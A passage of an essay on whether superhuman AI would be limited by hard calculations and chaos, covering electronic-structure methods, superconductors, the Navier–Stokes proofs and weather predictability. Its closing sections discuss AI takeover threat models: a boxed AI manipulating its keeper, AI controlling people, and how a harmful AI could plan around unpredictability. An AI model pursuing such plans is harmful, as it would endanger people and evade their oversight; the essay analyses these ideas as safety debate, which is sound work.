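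Better algorithms have since made GW calculations much faster than the times in the GW column. Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticGW-GPU*, calculated energy levels for silicon clusters with up to 35,144 electrons in minutes, using about 1,000 graphics processors. Instead of adding up contributions from every pair of electron states, their program averages over random mixtures of states. The time then grows almost in proportion to the number of electrons, partly because random errors average out better in a larger system. By the *N*⁴ rule, titotal's computer would need about three million years for that many electrons. The processors were thousands of times more powerful than titotal's computer, and the program calculates only one energy level at a time, but most of the gain came from the better algorithm. For small systems, a laptop can now be enough. *Efficient GW band structure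 calculations using Gaussian basis functions* (2025) reports a complete GW calculation on a laptop for an atomically thin material in about 24 hours.

Accuracy has improved much less. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compares calculated band gaps with measured ones. The best version of GW had an average error of about 0.3 eV, more than a quarter of silicon's band gap. Calculations with that version finished for only 101 of the 171 materials tried, all with six or fewer atoms in their repeating unit. The rest needed too much memory or time.

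Some of the agreement was also accidental. For diamond, the calculation gave a gap of 5.64 eV and the measured value is 5.5 eV, an error of less than 3%. But the calculation left out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the real gap by about 0.4 eV, and another approximation made the calculated gap too small by nearly the same amount.

In other cases the measurements were probably wrong. Großmann and colleagues calculated 4.07 eV for barium oxide, against a published measurement of 4.8 eV. Two older measurements gave about 4.1 eV, and the sample that gave 4.8 eV had signs of barium carbonate on its surface. Theory can therefore already catch some experimental errors. But because published measurements can be wrong, nobody could confirm an accuracy of 1% for every material without better ones.

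### What complexity theory proves

titotal says that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and that an AI could not get past it. There must be some such limit, but the important question is how far current methods are from it. One reader asked whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives part of an answer.

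Computer scientists call a computation efficient if the time it takes grows only as a power of the problem's size, such as *N*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check efficiently, even if finding them might take far longer. QMA is the corresponding class for quantum computers. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that anyone who could calculate *F* efficiently could also solve every problem in QMA efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that even a quantum computer cannot solve every problem in QMA efficiently, though nobody has proved it.

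Their proof uses electrons on a grid, with a magnetic field that can be set separately at each point. They showed how to choose the fields so that the electrons' lowest energy gives the answer to any given QMA problem. With an efficient formula for *F*, density functional theory would find that energy quickly. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) found that when an approximation replaces *F*, the calculation is still as hard as anything in NP in the worst case.

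These results rule out a fast method that works for every arrangement of electrons, but not fast methods that work on real materials. The hard cases need a specially chosen magnetic field at every point, while an ordinary crystal repeats the same few atoms. The proof also requires the error to shrink as the system grows, but Schuch and Verstraete note that a fixed error is usually good enough in practice and that density functional theory is highly successful.

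Physics also gives us a reason to doubt that the worst cases matter much. If a quantum computer can simulate nature efficiently, as most physicists expect, then a material whose lowest-energy state is too hard for a quantum computer to find would not reach that state quickly either. Glass, for example, gets stuck before reaching its lowest-energy state. To predict how a laboratory sample behaves, we need to know the state it is actually in, which may not be the lowest-energy one.

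### A molecule that seemed to need a quantum computer

The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and a carbon atom. Bacteria use it to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Many of its electrons are unpaired, so they have a huge number of possible arrangements with nearly the same energy. A standard model of the cluster has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which they can fill in more than 10³⁵ ways. Researchers often use this model to estimate what quantum computers could do for chemistry, and some had suggested that ordinary computers would never solve it.

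Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated the FeMo-cofactor model on ordinary computers in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. They aimed for an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 0.04 eV per molecule, which chemists call chemical accuracy. The errors in earlier calculations were around 60 times as large. The group realised that the low-energy states are mostly simple, but that the right one is hard to find among many competitors. They started with 78,750 rough guesses and ranked them with increasingly accurate methods, dropping the worst at each stage. The final answer relies on extrapolation, and a more rigorous calculation would take far more computation.

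On one of the largest supercomputers, the main calculations would take less than a minute under ideal conditions, and the more rigorous version about 23 hours. A quantum computer of a kind that nobody has yet built would take 8.6 hours, according to a recent estimate. Zhai and colleagues used the same equation and model as before. They attribute their success to insight into the structure of the states, so greater intelligence could plausibly have achieved it sooner.

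### Neural networks and AI agents

Neural networks have improved both density functional theory and calculations of the wavefunction itself. Microsoft's Skala uses a network to approximate the exchange-correlation energy. Luise, Huang and colleagues trained its current version on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated with slower, more accurate methods (*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, 2025). On a standard set of tests for molecules made of common light elements and their heavier relatives, its weighted average error is 2.80 kilocalories per mole. The best conventional formula they compared it with has an error of 3.23, and the computation that formula requires grows as *N*⁴ instead of *N*³. Adding more varied training data kept improving the results. For molecules at least, a network has made density functional theory more accurate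 as well as faster, which titotal had considered possible but uncertain.

Other networks represent the wavefunction directly. The network calculates the number for any combination of electron positions as needed, so the numbers for all combinations don't have to be stored. Training adjusts the network to lower the energy. *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used this method on molecules of up to 12 atoms and got errors of less than 1 kilojoule per mole, about a quarter of chemical accuracy. One of these molecules was benzene, which has 42 electrons and would need 10¹²⁶ numbers on the grid described above.

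The network's error for benzene falls as *P*^(−0.52), where *P* is its number of adjustable parameters, so cutting the error tenfold takes a network about 84 times as large. Returns diminish steeply, but there is no sign of a limit. The computing time needed to keep the error within chemical accuracy grows as about *N*^5.2, where *N* is the number of electrons, so a molecule with ten times as many electrons would take about 160,000 times as long. *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that current programs typically handle only tens of electrons.

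AI agents can also help run these calculations. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling large language model agents for high-fidelity many-body perturbation theory calculations*, asked seven agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to set up a GW calculation for silicon. Without help, they scored 54% on average. A typical mistake was to choose an inconsistent grid of points at one stage, which caused an error several stages later. On a newer and more complicated method, two of the agents averaged 19%, and access to the programs' source code raised this only to 30%. With instructions and tools written by experts, every agent got full marks, including those using small open models. The models tested are no longer the newest, but they seem to have lacked specialists' unwritten practical knowledge rather than knowledge of physics.

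### If the laws fit on a postcard, why experiment?

In 2026, readers discussing Amodei's views on diminishing returns argued about what experiments are for. One pointed out that our best laws of physics fit on a postcard and asked why, in principle, anyone would still need to experiment. On this view, experiments are needed to find the laws, but after that they only save computation, though often an enormous amount.

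Experiments save computation. A physicist can measure a band gap fairly easily, whereas calculating it accurately may take more memory than a large computer has. But when there are thousands of candidate materials, calculation can be cheaper than making and testing them all. Researchers often discard most candidates with a rough calculation, discard most of the rest with a better one, and test only the few that remain. A better mind could improve every stage of this process, even if none of its calculations were exact.

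Other readers replied that the laws describe how things change but not what exists to begin with. Someone who knew only the laws could not say anything useful about dogs, because whether dogs exist depends on the history of the Earth. Similarly, how well a block of silicon conducts depends on traces of phosphorus, and the amount in a particular block cannot be worked out from the laws alone. A gram of silicon has about 2 × 10²² atoms. If one in a million is phosphorus, listing the positions of all the phosphorus atoms would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ bits. An engineer usually needs only one number, the average concentration, but someone has to measure it.

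The reader who raised the postcard argument accepted that a superintelligence would need some more data, and doubted that it could practically work out biology by simulating every atom in a body. The reader still expected it to need far fewer experiments than humans do. That seems reasonable, but even with the best theory, it could not know what is in a sample that nobody has examined.

titotal draws a conclusion about safety from this. An AI that has to experiment needs more time, will make some mistakes and gives people more chances to notice what it is doing. Critics object that showing one plan to be too hard to calculate does not rule out the others, because a capable AI would look for a plan that avoids the difficult calculation. titotal answers that some tasks really are impossible, so people who expect an AI to succeed need to describe a plan that would work.

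### Principles that appear only in large systems

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson questioned an earlier form of the postcard argument. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that this lets us reconstruct the world from them. He argued that large systems behave in new ways that take as much creativity to understand as the fundamental laws did. Philosophers and physicists call such behavior emergence.

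Anderson's main example was symmetry. Schrödinger's equation for a molecule stays the same if left and right are swapped. In a molecule of ammonia, the nitrogen atom passes back and forth through the plane of the three hydrogen atoms some 24 billion times a second, so on average it spends equal time on each side. A sugar molecule could in principle turn into its mirror image in the same way, but it is so much larger that this practically never happens, and it stays left-handed or right-handed. Someone who considered only states as symmetric as the equation would miss how sugar behaves.

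Robert Laughlin and David Pines went further in *The Theory of Everything* (2000), saying that nobody could accurately solve the equation for electrons and nuclei with more than about ten particles, and that no computer ever would. The neural-network results for benzene's 42 electrons contradict this claim, at least for the lowest energy of a small molecule. Laughlin and Pines were right that storing the full wavefunction is impossible in practice, but they underestimated how much of it a good approximation can leave out.

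Their other argument has held up better. Some properties of large systems are exact even when the sample is impure and irregular. In the quantum Hall effect, for example, the electrical resistance of a thin layer in a strong magnetic field takes values that depend only on Planck's constant and the electron's charge, to better than one part in a billion. Physicists need a general principle to show that this result is exact for all samples, because an approximate calculation for one sample cannot show it.

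Emergence limits what anyone can achieve by brute calculation, but a better mind might still find general principles. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge who had attended Anderson's lectures, predicted that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier with no voltage across it. He also predicted that a steady voltage would make the current oscillate at a frequency fixed by the same two constants. Experimenters confirmed the current within a year. Laughlin and Pines themselves use Josephson's effect as an example of emergence.

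### Superconductors as a test

A superconductor carries electric current without any resistance below a certain temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered this in 1911 in mercury cooled to about 4 kelvins. Physicists had the equation for electrons by 1926, but nobody explained superconductivity until 1957, after Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg, Richard Feynman and others had tried and failed. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer then showed that vibrations of the crystal can make electrons attract each other weakly and form pairs. In the simplest version of their theory, the superconducting temperature is

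*T*_c ≈ 1.13 Θ e^(−1/λ),

where Θ is a temperature that reflects how fast the crystal's atoms vibrate and λ measures the strength of the attraction.

The formula helps explain why the problem was so hard. Physicists usually begin with a system they can solve and add corrections proportional to λ, λ², λ³ and so on. But when we expand e^(−1/λ) in this way, every term is zero, so someone who started from independent electrons could calculate a million corrections and never find superconductivity. Small errors in λ also cause large errors in the predicted *T*_c, since raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies *T*_c by more than five. Physicists in the 1930s would have benefited from a better idea but not from more computing power. In 1950 experimenters found an important clue: *T*_c depends on the mass of the atoms, which suggested that the atoms' vibrations were involved. A very good theorist might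 have solved the problem without this clue, twenty or more years sooner.

Chemists had known magnesium diboride since the early 1950s, and suppliers sold it as an ordinary laboratory chemical. In January 2001 Jun Akimitsu's group in Japan announced that it superconducts at 39 kelvins, far above any other simple metallic compound then known. Anyone with a sample and the equipment to cool it could have discovered this decades earlier, but physicists had been looking mainly at the types of metal in which they had already found good superconductors.

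Theorists soon explained the result with the ideas of 1957, and the methods for such a calculation already existed by the mid-1990s. A better mind would almost certainly have found this superconductor sooner, either by calculation or by noticing that nobody had tested a common chemical. In more recent cases, the calculation came first. In 2014 theorists in China predicted that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at about 200 kelvins under roughly two million times atmospheric pressure. The next year, experimenters in Germany reported superconductivity at 203 kelvins.

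**Copper oxides.** In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 30 kelvins in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Within a year other groups had found a related compound that superconducts above 90 kelvins, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. No theory had predicted this. French chemists had described a very similar oxide in 1985 but had not tested it at very low temperatures. A better mind could have suggested the test as soon as somebody made the compound, which would have saved perhaps a year or two. Predicting the oxide's superconductivity from Schrödinger's equation would have been much harder, and physicists still cannot make such predictions reliably.

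Forty years later, physicists have no agreed theory of why these materials superconduct. They have published a vast number of measurements, so a shortage of data is probably not the main problem. Much of the theoretical work concerns the Hubbard model, which reduces the material to a flat grid of sites. Electrons hop between neighbouring sites at a rate set by an energy *t*, and two electrons on the same site repel each other with an energy *U*. Each site can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two, so a grid of 1,024 sites has 4¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁶¹⁶, possible arrangements.

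Chen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model*, studied grids of this size with neural networks on up to 1,024 graphics processors. They used an AI assistant, Claude Code, to write parts of the program and run some of the calculations. The electrons can form a superconductor or stripes, in which charge and magnetism vary across the material in a regular pattern. The energies of these states differ by about 0.001*t* per site. In copper oxides, *t* is roughly 0.4 eV, so the difference is about a hundred times smaller than chemical accuracy.

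Because the differences are so small, the answer can depend on how researchers design the network. In the simplest version of the model, networks built around pairs of electrons produced a superconductor, and other networks produced stripes. On the largest grid, the striped state had slightly lower energy, and the review *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* (2026) reports that researchers now agree on stripes for this version. They disagree about the version in which electrons can also hop diagonally, as they do in copper oxides. *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025), which Chen co-wrote, found superconductivity alongside stripes in that version. A year later, Chen and colleagues found strong stripes with little or no superconductivity.

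In the latest study, *Multi-reference variational states resolve stripe selection and local d-wave pairing* (November 2026), Shang and Yang found that electrons pair up within each stripe. They could not detect the coordination between pairs in different stripes that superconductivity would require, but their margin of error allows a weak form of it, so the question remains open.

A better mind might find an idea that explains superconductivity in the copper oxides as neatly as electron pairs explained it in mercury. It would certainly find better approximations, as people have done repeatedly in the past few years. But stripes and superconductivity are nearly tied in energy, so the outcome may depend on small details of each compound. In that case there may be no short theory, and predicting a new superconductor of this kind would require calculating its energies to within a few ten-thousandths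 of an electronvolt.

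## Fluid flow and weather, where small errors grow

Physicists have known the law for ordinary fluids about a century longer than the law for electrons. Claude-Louis Navier published the equations in 1822, and George Gabriel Stokes derived them in their modern form in 1845. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. But until 2026 mathematicians did not know whether the equations always give finite answers. Computers are also far from powerful enough to track every eddy in a large flow. And many flows are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their starting conditions grow until prediction fails. AI has made much more progress on some of these obstacles than on others.

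### The Navier–Stokes problem

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0.

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, ν measures viscosity (internal friction), and **f** is any outside force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's *F* = *ma* for a small parcel of fluid, with the acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. The second means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Most of the difficulty comes from the term (**u**·∇)**u**, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change from place to place. Through this term, a fast region can make itself faster, while viscosity smooths out differences in speed.

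Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up or singularity. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* compares it to water that spins faster as it nears a bathtub drain, until its speed in the equations becomes infinite at a single point. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a weaker sense, but not that they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

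On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer 15 million dollars.

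The solution is a spinning column of fluid that shrinks towards a point. If τ is the time left before the singularity, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* gives the approximate behaviour of its core as

radius ∝ τ^(1/2), height ∝ τ^(1/2 − *h*), speed ∝ τ^(−1/2 − *h*),

where *h* is a fixed positive number below 0.01. The speed becomes infinite as τ reaches zero. The energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, or τ^(1/2 − 3*h*), so the energy of the core falls to zero even as its speed grows. Viscosity does not stop the process. It acts at a rate of about ν divided by the square of the radius, which grows as 1/τ, and the flow along the column speeds up at the same rate.

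Any flow satisfies the equations if we can choose the force, because we can define **f** as whatever makes the two sides equal. The hard part was keeping the force smooth, because it would otherwise become infinite around the edge of the column. The agents added ripples there that become ever finer as the singularity approaches, and the momentum the ripples carry cancels the infinite part of the force.

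People devised the general strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had spent several years building singular flows out of infinitely many layers. Terence Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026) describes the idea, which is to start with a smooth flow, add a small, rapidly varying correction that makes it more extreme but hardly changes the force, and repeat. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both OpenAI and a rival team, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, relied heavily on this work. Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI benefited from drafts the pair had put into its coding tool. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

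On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof of blow-up with no outside force. It too relied heavily on AI and has a version in Lean. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) outlines the method. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its shape at ever smaller sizes, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

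### What the proofs change

Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity. The proofs have since shown that the equations can break down by themselves, without an infinite external force.

A real fluid would stop obeying the equations before the singularity. We can estimate when from OpenAI's formulas. Ignoring constant factors and the small number *h*, the column's radius is about √(ντ) and its speed about √(ν/τ). For water, ν is 10⁻⁶ m²/s, so a trillionth of a second before the singularity, the column would be about a nanometre across and moving at about 1 km/s. The equations treat water as continuous and incompressible, but a nanometre is only a few molecules wide, and water compresses noticeably at 1 km/s because that is close to its speed of sound.

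The proof does not change weather forecasts. Weather programs average the air over cells several kilometres wide, so they could not represent such a column even if one formed. Freiberger (2026) writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the proof does not affect the situations in which people use the equations. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that engineers have solved the equations numerically for decades, and calls the properties at issue "of little interest in practice".

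Tao values such work mainly for its ideas, and sees solving the problem as only a stand-in for understanding. By that standard the work was unfinished in November, because people could follow the broad strategy of the unforced proof but still had to turn it into a proper paper.

Returns to intelligence were clearly high here. The question had been open for some 90 years, but once enough capable agents worked on it, they answered it within days, without any new measurements. However, this mathematical question had never been the obstacle for engineers.

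### Computing a flow from the equations

A lack of computing power held early weather forecasters back. In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour forecast that had taken him weeks to work out by hand. It predicted an enormous rise in pressure on a day when the pressure hardly changed. He estimated that keeping up with the world's weather would take 64,000 people with calculating machines. In 1950 a team using ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, took about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast.

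The atmosphere is hard to simulate because its motions span a huge range of sizes. Weather systems are 1,000 km across, while the smallest eddies are about a millimetre across. The lowest 10 km of the atmosphere has a volume of about 5 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, so dividing it into cells one millimetre wide would take about 5 × 10²⁷ cells, trillions of times more than any computer can store. Forecasters therefore use much larger cells and approximate formulas for processes inside them, such as cloud growth.

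Better hardware helps more here than with electrons, where each extra particle multiplies the work. If we halve the width of the cells, we need eight times as many, and the time steps must be half as long, so the work rises 16-fold. A computer a thousand times faster therefore allows cells between five and six times narrower. Although finer cells need so much more computing, forecasters have kept adding it for seventy years, and their forecasts have steadily improved.

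### The pinball calculation

Chaos limits prediction even when the law is simple and the computer is perfect. Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A ball bounces between three round disks on a pinball table without friction. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are *L* = 5 cm.

Suppose we know the ball's sideways position only to within a small distance δ. Two balls that far apart hit a disk at slightly different places, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. For a nearly head-on hit, these directions differ by an angle of δ/*R*. A reflection doubles this, so the balls leave at an angle of 2δ/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*δ/*R* apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by 2*L*/*R*, which is 5, and after *N* bounces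 it is

δ_*N* = 5^*N* δ₀.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so we can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Any error in the ball's direction, which Heninger ignores, would make the prediction worse.

If we turn the formula round, the number of bounces we can predict before the error reaches a size *D* is

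*N* = ln(*D*/δ₀)/ln 5.

| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 12.0 |

Each fivefold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by one bounce, however precise the measurement already was. The return on precision is therefore logarithmic. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the size of an atom instead of a tenth of a millimetre, extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

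A logarithm has no upper limit, so any limit on prediction must come from something else. Heninger gets one from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which states that the more precisely we fix an object's position, the less certain its velocity becomes. He puts the smallest possible starting error at about the size of an atom, but for a real pinball it is much smaller. Fixing the position of a steel ball of about 80 grams to within an atom's width makes its velocity uncertain by less than 10⁻²³ m/s, which is negligible. At a speed of 1 m/s, the best compromise between the two uncertainties is a starting error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m. That is more than ten million times smaller than an atom, yet it lets us predict only about 22 bounces instead of 12. Nobody could get near that precision, because the atoms in the ball and the disks vibrate.

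More intelligence would not change the quantum limit. A superhuman AI might build better cameras and smoother disks and so predict a few more bounces. It could also calculate things that do not depend on the exact path. If someone released a million balls, it could predict quite accurately what fraction would still be between the disks after ten bounces, but not which ones.

### Why weather forecasts run out

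Meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit might be absolute. Weather has structure at every size. The physicist Tim Palmer compares it to Russian dolls, with thunderclouds inside a large storm system and smaller eddies inside the thunderclouds, according to National Geographic's *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error in the small ones soon spoils the forecast of eddies twice as large, and so on up to whole weather systems.

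A simplified version of the argument shows why better measurement may not help much. Suppose each step up takes about as long as an eddy of that size takes to turn over. In turbulent air, this time is proportional to the size to the power ⅔, so halving the size cuts the time to 0.63 of what it was. If the last step takes a time *T*, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after

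*T*(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = *T*/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7*T*.

With *T* at five days, the total is about two weeks. Someone who knew the flow perfectly down to eddies of 1 km, a thousandth of the size of the largest, could already predict it for 99% of that time. Measuring everything smaller, down to single molecules, would add about three hours. The real atmosphere follows the ⅔ rule only up to a few hundred kilometres, so this is a simplified calculation, not a prediction of the actual limit. Each improvement in measuring the pinball adds the same number of bounces until the measurement reaches the limit set by quantum mechanics, but each improvement in measuring the air adds less time than the last, so the total would be bounded even without quantum mechanics.

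Lorenz called this the butterfly effect, according to *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014), although most people now use the phrase for ordinary chaos. Whether real fluids behave this way is unsettled. Critics say Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes. Palmer's reply to some of them, *Butterfly effects* (2024), calls their own model plausible but heuristic. It says that no rigorous proof or disproof exists, and cites work suggesting that large flows may be sensitive even to the motion of single molecules.

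The 2026 proofs are relevant to this question but don't settle it. As long as a flow stays smooth, we can in principle forecast it as far ahead as we like by making the starting error small enough. We have no such guarantee for a flow that blows up. But the proofs concern specially constructed flows, and nobody has shown that the atmosphere behaves like them.

Estimates from more realistic models are only slightly longer than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study which found that a tenfold reduction in today's starting errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics, at which point the forecasts had no skill left.

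### AI weather forecasts

AI forecasting models predict the weather without solving the equations. A typical one is a neural network trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. It takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. *GraphCast* (2022), from Google DeepMind, made a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the best conventional single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures.

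Such models are now in everyday use. The German weather service runs one, which *AICON* (2026) describes. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) write that AI models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures, with orders of magnitude less computation. The AI models do worse on extreme events unlike any in their training data.

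Experts had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of records, which is roughly how long it would take for the whole atmosphere to return close enough to an earlier state for the same weather to follow. That estimate was reasonable for a method that looks for a matching day in the past, but neural networks learned general patterns instead and needed only 40 years of records.

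But the models have not broken the two-week limit. Forecasters measure skill by correlating the predicted departures from normal weather with the actual ones, and usually count a forecast as useful while the correlation is above 0.6. By this measure, forecasts from a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained were useful for 9.1 days, and those from Pangu-Weather, a well-known Chinese model, were useful for 9.3 days.

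**Forecasts beyond 30 days, with hindsight.** Vonich and Hakim tested whether better starting data could extend the range of such a model. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the actual weather over the next 14 days, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Repeating this many times cut the average error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather instead of 14. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

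These were not real forecasts, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Some of the adjustments made up for faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses the same version of GraphCast to study the two kinds of error. The model's grid points are one degree apart, up to 110 km, so neither study covers small-scale weather.

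That is a serious gap, because Lorenz's argument depends on small scales. In the adjusted forecasts, errors doubled about every 5.8 days after the first day or two. If errors in the atmosphere grew the same way, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by about another 5.8 days.

AI forecasting models may fail to reproduce the fast growth of small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to larger ones, but the models missed the rapid initial growth of very small errors.

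Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on all the variables showed something like it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The same thing happened with Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, much as in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may have come from taking 24 times as many steps, each adding its own error.

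In their oddest result, a network trained to run the weather backwards reconstructed past weather usefully for 6.5 days. A physics-based program cannot run the weather backwards, because friction and mixing erase small differences, and a program that tries to restore them magnifies every error until it fails. For the same reason, it is hard to work out where each drop of milk was before someone stirred the coffee.

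Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones, but don't reproduce how fast errors in the small motions grow. This helps them forecast well a week ahead, when the small eddies can't be known anyway. It also makes a long forecast inside GraphCast poor evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month. Better evidence would be a model that repeatedly forecast the weather three weeks ahead before it happened, and none of these studies reports one.

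AI has therefore greatly reduced the computation needed to forecast the weather and modestly improved the forecasts. Better measurements might extend useful forecasts from nine or ten days to about 15, but intelligence alone would not supply those measurements. Nobody knows how to forecast much further ahead than that.

### The argument for low ceilings

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes from such cases that many skills depend on prediction, and that where chaos makes prediction impossible, even an unlimited intelligence will not be much better than a human. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. They play chess well, but computers play it far better. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times between the disks.

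On the same page, AI Impacts applies this to a story sometimes told about superhuman AI. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes how its keeper speaks to the next person, and after a long chain of events that no human could follow, factories exist that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because the outcome will depend on a chaotic system somewhere in the chain. Brains may be chaotic systems, since individual neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing within a second. Heninger and Johnson therefore think an AI might be unable to predict, and so to control, exactly what a person will do.

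The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that people advised by specialised AI could compete with a superhuman AI at running a company or a country.

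AI Impacts doubts this, even though it accepts much of the reasoning. Finding good rules of thumb is difficult, so a smarter agent may find better ones. The Swedish figures could also mean that voters and boards care about charm as well as intelligence. Chaos may make the advantage of a superhuman AI smaller than people expect, but that does not mean the advantage is close to zero.

Critics object more broadly that the argument would apply equally well to humans, who live among the same chaotic systems and have still reached the Moon. Humans did so by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to plan with. Showing that an AI could do little more would require showing that humans have already found nearly all of that regularity, and that does not follow from chaos theory.

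### Control without long forecasts

An agent can often plan around unpredictable steps, just as it can plan around calculations that are too hard. Heninger describes how expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, so it rarely goes near the disks. Similarly, a builder doesn't need to know whether it will rain on a certain day next year, because a roof works either way. An AI that wanted to harm people would have no reason to choose a plan that depended on how a small disturbance changed the weather when it could choose one that worked in any weather.

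Feedback is another way to deal with growing errors, as the Wright brothers found with their unstable aircraft. Suppose a player could see the pinball to within 0.1 mm and nudge it between bounces. Each bounce turns an error of 0.1 mm into 0.5 mm, and the player then corrects it back to 0.1 mm. The error never exceeds 0.5 mm, however long the game lasts. Without nudges, the same player would lose track of the ball after three or four bounces. The player needs to predict only one bounce ahead, but needs new information at every bounce. Control theorists have proved that the minimum is log₂ 5 bits per bounce, or about 2.3.

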